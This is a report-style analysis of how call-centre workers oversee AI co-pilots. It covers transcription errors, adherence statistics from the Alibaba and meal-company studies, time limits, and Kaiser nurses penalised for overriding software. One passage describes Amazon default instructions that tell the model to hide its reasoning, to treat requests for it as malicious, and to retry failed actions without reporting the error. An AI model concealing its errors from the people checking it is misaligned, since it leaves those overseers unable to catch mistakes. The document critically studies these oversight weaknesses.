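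Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, tested how transcription errors in a query affect systems that search for documents and answer from them. He had synthetic voices with four English accents read quiz questions, transcribed the recordings, and passed the text to four such systems. One question was which film had the director who was born earlier, *Hanuman Patal Vijay* or *Young and Dangerous: The Prequel*. In the transcript of the Nigerian-accented version, the first title became "Honourable Peter Vijay". The simplest system still answered, naming the other film, whose title was intact.

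Garbled names like this appeared in at least 87 per cent of the questions in that set that the systems got wrong because of transcription. The more elaborate systems, which searched several times or followed links between documents, usually gave more right answers overall, but they also lost more accuracy when they worked from transcripts. In the film example, one of them picked up the false name in its first round and built its next query around it. Bao used a small, older language model and included no step for checking answers, so a current co-pilot might do better. But the same kind of error can happen with other subjects, such as when a misheard product name leads the search to the manual for a different product.

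A search can also find nothing. By default, Google's tool doesn't show workers queries that produced no answer, and Google describes the option to display them as a testing aid. An empty panel may therefore mean that the caller hasn't asked anything yet, or that the company has no document on the subject. In its guide to writing instructions for the model, AWS advises companies that want the model to withhold an answer in some situations to have it respond with "I don't have an answer", which is a clearer signal than an empty panel.

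### The draft

Earlier co-pilots mostly pointed workers to an article or a prewritten answer. Google Cloud now lists its tools for suggesting articles and frequently asked questions as deprecated, meaning it is phasing them out. Its current features write answers, coach the worker and summarise the conversation.

Google's documentation contains an example of what can go wrong at this stage. A customer asks when he will get his refund, and the sample reply is that it will arrive "in 7 days" after the company has processed the return. According to the passage cited as its source, processing itself may take "up to 7 additional business days" once the parcel reaches the return centre. The reply therefore presents the maximum time for processing as a fixed time for the refund that follows. The example is an illustration for software developers, not a record of a real call, but the mistake is realistic,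 and a worker who opened the source could catch it by reading one sentence.

AWS offers filters against such errors, but its *Customize Connect AI agents* claims only that they "limit incorrect information", so workers still have to find the rest.

Opening the source wouldn't help the worker catch the misheard date. The co-pilot has "5 March" in its context, counts 31 days to 5 April and drafts a polite refusal. The arithmetic is correct, the reply names the right headphones, and the policy does set a limit of 30 days from delivery, so checking it would support the refusal. Everything on her screen agrees because it all depends on the same wrong word. Only something that doesn't depend on that word, such as the courier's record or the customer himself, can reveal the mistake.

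Source links therefore protect against errors in drafting much better than against errors in transcription or purpose. CX Today's *Microsoft Showcases How Copilot Augments Contact Center Experiences*, a trade-press report, describes Microsoft's "check source" button as giving workers more trust in an answer. That trust is justified when the doubt is about the policy's content, but not when it is about whether the policy fits the caller.

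The wording of the draft also affects the chance that someone will catch a mistake. If the worker reads out "your headphones arrived on 5 March, so the 30 days ended yesterday", the customer can correct her on the spot, but he may believe her if she says only that the return period has ended.

A co-pilot can also be set up to hide its reasoning and some of its errors from the worker. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese IT company, reproduced the default instructions that Amazon gives the language model in one of its assistants for call workers. Under these instructions, the model must never reveal its reasoning, even on request, and must treat such requests as malicious. If an attempt to use another program fails because of missing or badly formatted input, the model should correct the input and try again without mentioning the error. These rules keep the screen tidy and may protect the system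 from abuse, but the worker loses a hint that something in the request was unclear. Companies can replace the defaults with their own instructions.

### What the screen makes easy

NICE inContact's *Agent Assist Applications in MAX* describes a bookseller's call worker answering a question about where a customer's e-books are kept. The co-pilot offers three prewritten answers, and she chooses the second. She has to read all three to compare them, whereas with a single suggestion she would only have to decide whether to use it, and would have to write her own answer if she rejected it. But a longer list does not protect against an early error. In the refund call, all three options might be refusals, one of them with a voucher and another with an apology.

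The order and labelling of suggestions matter too. Genesys' *Agent Assist tab* (2026), a guide for call workers, says that the newest suggestion always appears at the top and that prewritten answers may carry a confidence percentage. The software produces this figure by matching the conversation to entries in the knowledge base, so a high percentage suggests that the entry resembles the question. It doesn't show whether the entry is out of date or this customer is an exception. Genesys warns that the highest-rated answer isn't necessarily right and tells workers to use their experience.

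Some products show suggestions only when the worker asks for them. Cisco's guide for call workers tells them to click "Get Assistance" to see suggestions, which gives them time to form their own view first. Google's tool, by default, generates a suggestion whenever the customer sends a message. One Genesys product automatically displays up to three articles, but workers can switch this off if they find it overwhelming. Each design leaves workers formally free to ignore the co-pilot, but the designs differ in how often workers have to ignore it and whether they have a chance to think before a suggestion appears.

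Newer co-pilots can act as well as advise. AWS announced in *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) that its assistants could look up a customer's orders, calculate a refund and start the return. Under the default instructions that Classmethod published, the assistant must ask each time before taking any action that the company has marked as needing confirmation, and a worker can't give it blanket permission in advance. This safeguard covers only the actions that the company chooses to mark. Workers also learn little from a request to confirm unless the screen shows the facts behind it. For example, "Close this return as out of time?" is easy to approve if the screen doesn't show where the delivery date came from.

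Vendors make workers responsible for checking co-pilots' suggestions. Microsoft's *Ask a question* tells workers that "It's your responsibility to review and edit the suggested content", and Cisco instructs them to verify each suggestion before sharing it. In *What Is a Co-Pilot?*, written for the software company Puzzel, Lund describes co-pilots as "always keeping the human in control". These statements give workers formal discretion, but their effective discretion on a live call also depends on how long they have to read.

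### Phone and chat

A 60-word suggestion takes about 15 seconds to read. On the phone, the worker has to read it while listening or talking, or else leave the customer in silence. In chat, she has time to read it twice before the customer wonders about the delay. She also has the customer's exact words in front of her, so "ninth" can't be misheard as "fifth", though the customer may still mistype an order number.

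However, chat makes it easier to pass on a suggestion unread. Cisco advises phone workers to put the guidance into their own conversational style, but in chat they can click an icon to copy the text and use it unchanged. Workers can copy a reply without understanding it, whereas they need some grasp of its meaning to rephrase it aloud, and stumbling over the explanation may make them realise that it doesn't make sense. Workers may also have several chats open at once, which Cisco's software handles by showing suggestions only for the active one. They may then spend the extra reading time that chat gives them on another customer.

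Neither channel is clearly better for oversight. Phone workers have less time, but they hear the customer's tone and hesitation, and any words the software got wrong. Chat workers have a better chance to check the co-pilot's output if the company gives them few enough conversations.

### The record

During the call or when it ends, the software drafts a summary and fills in forms. Workers at the power company appreciated having less to type, but the drafts needed a lot of correction. The co-pilot produced long descriptions in everyday language, while the company wanted short entries in its standard terms. One team leader said that typing an entry herself might have been faster than trimming a template.

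Errors in the address field were more serious. The worker had to choose the address in a pop-up window and add the details by hand. The system then filled in the matching local power supply unit, which affected who later got the job. If the address was wrong, the unit would be wrong too, but the two fields would look consistent. The team leader said that accepting the default suggestions without checking would lead to "many errors". Correcting them meant going back through the same window, so the design made it slower to correct a suggestion than to accept it.

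Workers treated the co-pilot's emotion labels differently. Most ignored them, since they could hear and judge for themselves how a customer felt. One said the software measured mood only by volume and often mistook a normal voice for a bad attitude. Workers apparently had nothing to lose by disagreeing with the labels, and they had no form to correct, so ignoring the labels took no effort.

Qin and colleagues don't report how often workers corrected a form or let an error through, because they relied mainly on interviews and didn't analyse the software's logs. Three of the researchers worked for Guangxi Power Grid, and all the interviews came from one regional centre. The study is good evidence of where workers ran into trouble and how they coped, but not of how many errors they missed.

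An error becomes harder to catch once it is saved in the record. Suppose the worker refuses the refund and saves a summary stating that the headphones arrived on 5 March. When the customer rings again a week later, he reaches a different worker, whose screen shows the delivery date, the earlier refusal and the reason for it before he speaks. The first worker could have caught the mistake by listening to him, but the second never heard that call. If the customer now says that the parcel came on 9 March, his account will conflict with the company's record.

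## How often workers accept, edit or ignore suggestions

Chat software can log whether a worker sends a suggestion unchanged, edits it first or writes her own reply. Researchers call the use of a suggestion "adherence", which is complete if she sends it unchanged and partial if she edits it. A large experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, gives good reasons not to treat low adherence as proof that workers think for themselves, as a company might, or high adherence as proof that they approve suggestions without checking them, as a critic might.

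### The experiment

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a co-pilot on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. The workers used text chat to handle problems after a sale, and more than three-quarters of their chats were about refunds. Customers dealt with a chatbot first and reached a worker by asking for a person.

The experiment involved 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job and about four months on average. Alibaba chose 2,895 of them at random to receive the co-pilot on 23 January 2024, while the other 3,045 worked without it until after the experiment ended on 19 February. The data cover about 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the experiment. Workers had access to the co-pilot in about 544,000 of these chats.

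The co-pilot diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, both shown in a separate box. For example, it might identify that the customer was asking about an exchange and offer to speed it up. The worker could send this text with one click, copy it into the chat and edit it, or ignore it. She had full formal discretion over the wording, but Alibaba's standard procedures determined which solutions she could offer. She usually had two or three chats open at once, and the average chat lasted just under eight minutes.

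### Access and use

Workers who have a co-pilot might not use it, so Ni and colleagues report two effects. The effect of access is the difference in outcomes between workers who had the co-pilot, whether or not they used it, and workers who did not have it. This is roughly what a company gains by switching the tool on. The effect of use is the estimated change in outcomes if a worker went from using suggestions in none of her chats to using them in all of them.

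The researchers estimate the effect of using the co-pilot by dividing the effect of access by the amount that access increased use. Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and the share of chats with a suggestion by 0.228, which gives an effect of use of 0.184 points. Comparing users with non-users directly would make the co-pilot look worse than it was, because workers with poor ratings used it more.

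| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.042 higher | 0.184 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 1.2 points lower | 5.4 points lower |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No detectable change | No detectable change |

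This calculation assumes that the co-pilot makes no difference to workers who don't send its suggestions. But a worker could read the diagnosis, realise she had misunderstood the customer and type a better reply of her own, and the log would record no use. Ni and colleagues estimated that access raised the ratings of workers who never sent a suggestion by 0.039 points, almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Some workers who appear to have ignored the co-pilot may therefore have learned something from it.

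### Faster chats, same problems

After 38 per cent of chats, customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the co-pilot did not change that rate. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's procedures stayed the same throughout. The co-pilot could help workers find an approved solution sooner and explain it better, but they still had no authority to offer a different one.

Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, found a similar limit at an American company that delivers prepared meals. The company gave its chat workers a co-pilot on randomly chosen dates between January and September 2021. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, reports that the study covered 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. With the co-pilot, workers replied 22 per cent faster, and newcomers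 gained most. Customers' messages also became more positive by the end of the conversation.

Repeat complaints were an exception. Workers answered them faster, but customers' mood barely improved. Some customers, for example, kept receiving the wrong meals after the company opened a new fulfilment centre. The co-pilot could help workers identify the cause, and they could offer credit, but one customer replied that this was "not a solution".

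At Alibaba, customers also contributed less to the conversation when workers used suggestions. They wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and gave more brief replies such as "yes" and "okay". This saves customers trouble if the worker's diagnosis is right. But if the worker opens with a diagnosis that is plausible but wrong, the customer may simply agree and never send the photograph or longer account that would have shown the mistake.

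### Who used the suggestions

Workers with access to the co-pilot sent a suggestion unchanged in 17.1 per cent of their chats and sent an edited one in 4.4 per cent. They used no suggestions in the remaining 78.5 per cent.

Ni and colleagues also calculated a rate for each worker on each day and averaged these rates, which gives 28.7 per cent overall, 21.9 per cent for unedited use and 7.0 per cent for edited use. The overall figure is higher by this method because it gives quiet and busy days equal weight, and workers used suggestions in a larger share of their chats on quiet days. By either method, unedited use was at least three times as common as edited use.

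Use of the co-pilot varied widely between workers. Of those with access, 17.9 per cent never used it, while 6.2 per cent used it in every chat. Over the four weeks, use of unedited suggestions rose steadily, while use of edited suggestions stayed roughly flat.

Workers used suggestions more if they were newer or had previously had lower ratings, longer chats or fewer chats open at once. The fifth of workers with the lowest previous ratings used suggestions in 39.3 per cent of chats, compared with 18.3 per cent for the fifth with the highest. The type of problem mattered much less. Workers were only one or two percentage points more likely to use a suggestion for a refund, an exchange or a repair than for an unusual problem.

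### Why the best workers did worse

The lowest-rated fifth of workers gained most from access. Their ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points, while those of the top fifth fell by 0.28. In the top group, the share of ratings that were 1 or 2 rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of customers who returned with the same problem rose by 0.9 percentage points. The top group still averaged higher ratings during the experiment, at 3.85 compared with 2.98 for the lowest group. The estimated effect of use on the top group is much larger, a fall of 1.5 points, but it applies to a worker who goes from using no suggestions to using them in every chat, and this group used them in fewer than one chat in five.

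Ni and colleagues found little evidence that bad suggestions were to blame. The problem type the co-pilot identified matched the category the worker recorded at the end about as often for the best workers as for the worst. The best workers used fewer suggestions and took no longer to decide on them. They also had no more chats open than similar workers without the co-pilot.

Ni and colleagues think that the co-pilot disrupted the best workers' routine. It sped up the opening of a chat, and these workers seem to have responded by switching to other customers more often, which left the first customer waiting. About half of their switches were to chats where they still had to identify the problem or propose a solution. By the estimates for full use, the best workers spent about 27 per cent more time away from a chat and took 9 per cent longer to reply, with most of the delay in the later stages,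 after the co-pilot's contribution. The share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. The increase in time away is only weakly significant, and the researchers say only that the evidence is consistent with disruption.

If they are right, the co-pilot could make a worker serve her customers less well even if she judged every suggestion correctly. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions would not show this kind of harm.

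Chance could account for part of the best workers' decline in ratings and part of the worst workers' gain. The study ranked workers by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Some of the top fifth had probably had a lucky month, so their ratings would have fallen anyway, and some of the bottom fifth would have recovered. Comparing top workers who had the co-pilot with top workers who lacked it would remove this effect. But the published model appears to use a single trend over time for all workers, and its estimates are close to each group's raw change minus a small general rise. In the second-lowest group, for example, ratings rose by 0.26 points and the estimated effect is 0.19.

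### Judgment, habit or indifference

A worker who uses a fifth of the suggestions she receives might be picking out the good ones, clicking from habit when she is tired or rushed, or so uninterested in the tool that she uses it only when a suggestion catches her eye.

Workers at Alibaba used a suggestion in 22.8 per cent of chats where the co-pilot's category for the problem matched the one they recorded at the end, and in 19.1 per cent of chats where it did not. This is the best evidence that they exercised judgment, and the gap was similar for the best and worst performers. But the gap is small. Workers who screened out every wrong diagnosis would rarely have used a suggestion when the categories differed.

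However, the 19.1 per cent is not the rate at which workers passed on bad advice. Ni and colleagues counted generic text such as "How may I help you?" as a mismatch unless it was the customer's first contact, although sending it does no harm. A suggestion about a refund would count as a match in a refund chat even if it gave the wrong date. Workers also chose the final category themselves, perhaps under the influence of the suggestion.

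Zhang and Narayandas also found that workers at the meal company used 1.8 percentage points fewer of the suggestions when the company's chatbot had just failed to understand the customer. They suggest that the failure may have made workers trust the company's AI less, or that workers may have sensed that the customer was tired of dealing with machines. If workers had lost trust, they suggest, managers could remind them of the AI's superior performance. This would be sensible if the rejected suggestions were good, but the adoption figures don't measure their quality.

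The steady rise in unedited use at Alibaba is the first reason to think workers may accept suggestions out of habit. Ni and colleagues attribute the overall rise in use to growing familiarity, which is plausible, since workers may have learned which suggestions they could safely send unedited. But workers may equally have begun reading suggestions less carefully, and the log would look the same in either case.

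At the meal company, use of suggestions rose as the day went on, by about half a percentage point for every ten conversations a worker had completed. The effect is modest, at less than three percentage points after 50 conversations. Zhang and Narayandas suggest fatigue as a possible reason.

In a companion study, *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked the company's workers to rate their mood each day. The co-pilot improved the mood of those who worked only in chat, but across the workforce it made very positive ratings less likely. In interviews, workers described solving customers' problems as rewarding, and the researchers suggest that AI could reduce this to "a mechanical clicking task". That would weaken workers' motive to check suggestions, though the study did not measure how carefully they checked them.

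Alibaba's own survey of 834 workers, five months after the experiment, also suggests that workers follow the co-pilot more when they are under pressure. Two-thirds said they tended to follow it during busy periods, and only 9 per cent when work was light. About half said they followed it in complex cases that required them to review the customer's history, compared with 28 per cent for simple cases. A co-pilot saves the most time in complex cases, but its answers would also be hardest for workers to check in those cases.

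The survey results on workload don't match the logs, in which workers were slightly less likely to use a suggestion when they had more chats open. The survey may have covered a slightly different group of people. Nearly a fifth of respondents said they had worked for more than two years, but everyone in the experiment had started less than a year before it. Those respondents may have counted earlier jobs, or Alibaba may also have surveyed workers outside the experiment.

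Decision times also leave open how carefully workers checked the suggestions. The average recorded decision took six to eight seconds, depending on the performance group. That is long enough to read two short lines, so the typical worker probably wasn't clicking blindly. Workers couldn't have looked much up in that time, though those who had already read the chat and opened the order might not have needed to. An average can also combine many instant clicks with a few long pauses.

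The 17.9 per cent who never used a suggestion may have been indifferent, but some may have read the suggestions for a morning and decided they were not worth the trouble. Those workers would have made a considered judgment about the tool and no longer needed to judge each suggestion. In the survey, 35 of the highest-ranked workers left comments, and about half of them raised concerns about accuracy.

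All three explanations probably apply to some of the workers, but much of the variation in use seems to come from general attitudes or routines that workers brought to the tool. Decisions about particular suggestions seem to have made a smaller difference. The lowest-rated group used suggestions more than twice as often as the highest-rated group, although the mix of problems barely differed between performance groups. If use had depended mainly on the quality of each suggestion, workers with a similar mix of problems should have used the co-pilot at similar rates.

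### Same adherence, different oversight

Suppose three workers each receive 100 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong. The first checks them all and sends only those she has confirmed. The second works normally for most of the day but accepts every suggestion that appears in the last hour. The third has stopped looking at the suggestions.

| Worker | Suggestions sent | Wrong suggestions sent | Good suggestions not sent |
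|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Clicks when tired | 20 | 4 | 64 |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The first two workers have the same adherence, although only one of them is overseeing the co-pilot. The third ignores every suggestion, so she passes on none of the co-pilot's errors, but she hasn't detected any either and would have ignored a perfect suggestion too. Her customers depend on her own answers, which may be better or worse than the co-pilot's.

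To tell these workers apart, a company has to know which suggestions were wrong. It could then calculate a detection rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the human reviewer catches. Neither the Alibaba logs nor the meal company's adoption figures record whether each suggestion was correct. Ratings and repeat contacts can't replace that record, because a customer may be happy with a false promise or angry about a correct refusal.

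Edits are not a reliable sign of oversight either. The careful worker in the table made none, and correcting a wrong delivery date and changing "Hello" to "Hi" both count as partial adherence.

The two companies' rates are not comparable because the researchers defined use differently. Ni and colleagues included suggestions that workers copied and then edited, while Zhang and Narayandas counted a suggestion only if its exact words appeared in the worker's reply. Under the second definition, a worker who changed "How can I help you?" to "What can I do for you?" would not have adopted the suggestion, but one who typed the same greeting herself would appear to have adopted it. Many of the meal company's suggestions were courtesies like this, since the co-pilot was designed to guide workers through offering help, apologising, acknowledging the customer's feelings and giving thanks. Workers' willingness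 to send an apology unedited is weak evidence of whether they would send a wrong refund decision unedited.

These ambiguities matter more when a company uses the logs to decide what to automate. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe a system in which support staff accept or correct the software's proposed steps. The software uses their responses to learn when it can act alone and when it should ask. It now completes 45 per cent of sessions automatically, and the researchers report no loss of support quality. But this kind of training treats acceptance as a sign that the step was right. If busy staff at another company accepted steps without checking them, the software could learn to repeat mistakes without asking anyone.

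### How far the Alibaba results apply now

The experiment is strong evidence of what happened when Alibaba gave this co-pilot to new workers for four weeks, but its usage rates are a poor guide to other workplaces. Even among these novices, workers with longer service used suggestions less, so experienced staff might use them even less. Phone workers have to speak any suggestion themselves, and a log may not show whether a worker who explains something in her own words got it from the screen.

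Pay may also affect how workers use suggestions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Taobao's workers in the summer of 2024 as remote gig workers who earned a set amount per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus. Pay per chat gives workers a reason to accept suggestions that save time, while the bonus gives them a reason to avoid any that might annoy the customer. Salaried workers with generous time targets face different pressures.

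Language models have also improved greatly since early 2024, and many co-pilots now draft whole replies. Workers would have good reason to accept more suggestions from a better tool, but they would also see fewer errors and might check less as a result. A rise in adherence could reflect better suggestions, less checking, or both.

Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier experiment, cite *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of technical-support workers, among those in which AI makes suggestions or drafts text while people "remain the primary decision makers and communicators". This was also true of Alibaba's January co-pilot. In August 2024, however, Alibaba ran an experiment with 647 workers in which an AI agent answered some customers directly. The agent took on only standard problems, which made up about 6 per cent of chats, and a worker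 supervised each of these chats and could take over.

The AI agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision and finished 35 per cent of them without a worker taking over. Monitoring software called in a worker for another 53 per cent, usually because the AI could not handle the problem. Workers stepped in on their own initiative in the remaining 12 per cent.

That last figure isn't comparable with the 78.5 per cent of chats in which workers sent no suggestion in the earlier experiment, although it may look like an override rate. In January, a suggestion reached the customer only if the worker sent it, whereas in August the AI agent carried on talking unless the worker intervened. A worker who was too busy or too bored to look at the AI's output could therefore easily let its errors through in August, which could not have happened in January.

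Wang and colleagues compared the supervised chats with similar ones that workers had handled alone. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings were about half a point lower than in the matched chats, and slightly fewer customers seem to have returned with the same problem. When the software called workers in because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and the rate of repeat contacts was 6 percentage points higher. These takeovers tended to come later in the conversation, and after taking over, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution.

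## When instructions and time limits make a suggestion binding

Taobao's workers were free to ignore the co-pilot, and nearly a fifth of them never used a suggestion. Workers elsewhere may get similar suggestions but have far less choice, because their employer tells them to follow the co-pilot or leaves them no time to do anything else. A company can do either without changing the software.

### Advice at one company, orders at another

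In 2022, the non-profit Partnership on AI published *AI and Job Quality*, for which its researchers asked 20 customer service workers in India to keep diaries about the AI they used at work, and interviewed 11 of them. The researchers found participants through a recruitment firm so that workers could take part independently of their employers. The software scanned calls and chats for key phrases, suggested what the customer's problem might be and offered possible solutions. Workers also received pop-up instructions to speak more slowly, greet the caller according to the script or end the call by a certain time.

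Some employers made clear that these prompts were suggestions and expected workers to use their own judgment about what the customer needed. Others expected workers to follow the prompts closely and disregard them perhaps only in extreme circumstances. Workers in both groups described prompts they judged to be wrong. Those who could act on their judgment felt more control over the quality of their service.

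The workers who had to comply had also noticed errors, so they apparently had enough evidence and skill to spot them, but they lacked the authority to act. A company that asked them only whether they could spot a bad prompt would be reassured, even though customers would still get the bad advice.

The employers also differed in how they used the software's feedback. Some used it only for coaching, so a worker warned that her call sounded heated could keep speaking loudly because the caller was hard of hearing. Others used it in performance evaluations, where such context was often missing. Partnership on AI found that this made the evaluations more arbitrary, although managers had probably meant to make them more rigorous. Some workers expressed sympathy in a more formulaic way because their assessments depended on complying with the software.

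Workers largely agreed that AI had made their jobs less intellectually challenging. The Indian workers spent less time and energy working out why a customer had called and what might help. Many people in the wider study, which also covered warehouse workers and data labellers, liked the easier work, but many others preferred a harder job. The call workers also valued software that logged details for them, because it reduced the strain on their eyes and wrists. But a worker who no longer diagnoses the problem herself has less reason to form her own view before the prompt appears, so she has less to compare the prompt with.

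The study is small and relies on workers' accounts. It doesn't show whether customers got better answers where prompts were optional, or whether any two employers used the same product. Partnership on AI suggests that companies that give workers a lot of autonomy will see more value in non-binding tools, so the difference may partly reflect what each company chose to buy. The fieldwork ended in March 2022, before co-pilots that write their own replies became common.

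Comparing managers within one company avoids some of these problems. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers at the telecommunications company BT and the outsourcing company Teleperformance, in Britain and Greece. Workers at BT said that individual managers decided how strictly to apply data from the company's systems. One said that managers would "chop and change" which figures they monitored, and another that "it really comes down to management styles". The interviews show how much managers matter, but they mostly concerned breaks, call times and other performance measures, so they don't establish how often workers overrode a co-pilot.

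### What an override costs the worker

A worker who doubts a suggestion has to decide whether to do anything about it. Checking it, and overriding it if it is wrong, is worthwhile to her only if the expected benefit of a better answer exceeds the time cost plus the expected penalty:

p × B > T + q × F

Here p is the chance, as she sees it, that the suggestion is wrong and that she can correct it. B is the value to her of giving the customer the right answer in that case, which may include pride in her work and relief at avoiding an angry call later. T is the burden on her of the extra time and effort. The chance that she gets into trouble is q, and F is how bad the trouble would be.

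In this version of the refund call, the numbers are invented and pounds are only a common unit. The co-pilot suggests a refusal, but the customer has mentioned that his parcel came late, and the worker thinks there is a one-in-four chance the suggestion is wrong. Preventing a wrong refusal is worth £4 to her, so the expected benefit of checking is £1. Finding the courier's record takes 90 seconds and effort she values at 20p, so she checks if there is no time limit or penalty.

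Suppose the company now tells workers to keep every call under six minutes, and checking the co-pilot's suggestion would take this call over the limit. One in ten long calls leads to a meeting with a supervisor, which she would pay £15 to avoid. Checking therefore carries an expected penalty of £1.50, so she reads out the suggested refusal without checking it.

| Invented example | No time limit | Six-minute limit |
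|---|---|---|
| May she override? | Yes | Yes |
| Expected benefit of checking | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Time cost | £0.20 | £0.20 |
| Expected penalty | £0 | £1.50 |
| Does she check? | Yes | No |
| Chance of error above which she checks | 5% | 42.5% |

The policy on overrides is the same in both columns. Without the time limit, she checks any suggestion that she thinks has more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. With it, she checks only when the chance is above 42.5 per cent, so errors will reach the customer even when she half suspects them.

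A six-minute target for an agent's monthly average would leave her more room to check suggestions than a six-minute limit on each call, though managers might describe either rule as a six-minute target. Suppose she takes 1,200 calls a month and averages five minutes and 55 seconds. The monthly target then leaves her 6,000 seconds, enough for 66 checks of 90 seconds, or about three a day, which she can save for the suggestions she doubts most. With a limit on each call, she can't use time saved on one call to check a suggestion on another.

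Other employers penalise the worker only when she overrides a suggestion. A large enough penalty will stop her from doing so even when she is certain that the suggestion is wrong. If correcting a mistaken refusal is worth £4 to her, but every rejected prompt earns her a demerit that she would pay £5 to avoid, she will send the refusal even though she knows it is mistaken.

The customer has much more at stake than she does. A one-in-four chance of recovering £60 is worth £15 to him, which would easily justify 90 seconds of her time, but his loss affects her decision only as far as she cares about it. The company can narrow this gap at little expense. Putting the courier's record on her screen would make checking quicker, and excluding checking time from her measured call length would reduce the expected penalty.

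Workers don't do these calculations, but they learn which calls get people into trouble. The inequality also leaves out the chance that the worker's correction is wrong, which is higher when she is new.

### Fifteen minutes at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a health provider with more than 12 million patients, mostly in California, employs nurses to give advice by phone and judge how urgently callers need care. In The Markup's investigation *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (July 2026), seven current and former nurses said that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting, and that call time counts towards their monthly scores.

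Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, who has worked there since 2010, took a call last year from a suicidal man. It lasted more than an hour because she had to stay on the line until the police reached him. She knew while they talked that the call would throw off her average for weeks. To bring her average back to 15 minutes after a single one-hour call, she would have to finish 45 other calls in 14 minutes each.

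She stayed on the line because a man's life was at stake, and no plausible penalty would outweigh that. Time pressure has more influence when the need is real but less extreme. Another nurse, who spoke anonymously, took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse soon realised that the woman was in shock and needed someone to talk to. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back because she feared a lower score and a reprimand.

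The nurses said they must also follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. Pa Vue, another nurse, recalled losing marks for repeating advice to a patient whose unusual symptoms made her worry about the patient's heart. As a union representative in performance meetings, she had also seen nurses receive lower scores for going against software recommendations based on their professional opinion. California lawmakers were considering a bill to protect nurses from retaliation for overriding the software in this way.

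Kaiser denies that it uses average handle time to assess performance or enforces call-time metrics. It says that people review and oversee any tools it uses in its call centres, but it declined to discuss particular systems. The Markup cites no scorecards or internal documents that would settle the dispute between Kaiser and the nurses. Several of the nurses had union roles, and their union was about to negotiate a contract in which AI was likely to be an issue, so they had an interest in the story. But through those roles they had also sat in on colleagues' meetings and could describe more than their own treatment. The union represents about 1,000 nurses in Kaiser's call centres, so seven accounts are too few to establish how common the practice is.

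Even if Kaiser is right that it enforces no time limit, nurses who expect criticism for long calls will still hurry. Sanchez said she had never seen a nurse dismissed for long calls, but she had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found that the nurse had done everything right except finish within 15 minutes. If managers hold such meetings, the company's statement to journalists will do little to reassure nurses.

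There is little evidence of harm to patients. The journalists asked California's health insurance regulator for its records in 2024 and found no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. But a patient who never heard a fourth piece of advice wouldn't know there was anything to complain about. The nurses can't say whether patients were harmed either, because their contact with a patient ends with the call.

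### When software checks every call

Renzo Bahala, a 21-year-old trainee in the Philippines, answers calls for a US credit card company through the outsourcing company Concentrix. He told Rest of World, a news site, that his co-pilot was "helpful". It brings up information about the caller and makes suggestions during the conversation. But he said his calls couldn't run longer than five to seven minutes, and that every stutter, pause, mispronounced word or departure from the script earned him a demerit.

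At his previous employer, people checked a random selection of calls, so an occasional error or a longer conversation could go unnoticed. At Concentrix, software monitors every call, and a manager sometimes double-checks its results. This raises q, the chance of getting into trouble. Suppose again that a demerit is as bad as losing £5. If a supervisor hears one call in 240 and spots every departure from the script in it, the expected penalty for departing from the script is about 2p. If software catches every departure, it is £5. A rule that workers could quietly bend when it didn't suit a customer becomes binding when the company can detect every breach.

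Bahala said he used to answer at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift and now answers that many before lunch. If lunch comes halfway through the shift, his average time per call has fallen from about 16 minutes to eight. The co-pilot may not be the main reason, because he also changed employers and probably takes different kinds of calls now. Other outsourcing workers told Rest of World that co-pilots made them more efficient, but that their targets had been rising since 2022. A co-pilot that saves a minute on each call could give workers time to check its suggestions, but only if their employer doesn't fill that time with more calls.

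Concentrix did not respond to the journalists' questions, and it is unclear from Bahala's account whether he would lose marks for ignoring the co-pilot's suggestions, as he does for leaving the script. If he wouldn't, he can reject bad advice but has very little time to find anything better.

A compulsory procedure and a time limit can also conflict. A BT worker told Dencik and colleagues that he knew nearly all the processes for the company's products but still had to go through the scripts. This made his calls longer, while managers wanted him on the phone for "as little time as possible". Such a worker can save time only on the unscripted parts of the call, such as letting the customer explain. Another BT interviewee described an older colleague who tended to listen to the customer before starting on the work. The colleague was intelligent but slow by the company's measures, and the company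 eventually managed him out.

### Scripts, decisions and stress

The best figures on how many workers face such rules are older. For *Making Call Center Jobs Better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) surveyed about 2,100 US call workers represented by the Communications Workers of America. A quarter had to use the company's scripts word for word, and another 39 per cent could change them only slightly. About a third had little or no discretion over decisions such as adjusting a price or issuing a credit, while 14 per cent had significant or complete discretion.

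Workers with more control over their conversations reported less stress. Of those under high stress, 70 per cent had to follow scripts exactly or with only slight changes, compared with 47 per cent of those under low stress. Workers under high stress were also more likely to have little or no discretion over decisions (38 per cent compared with 20 per cent).

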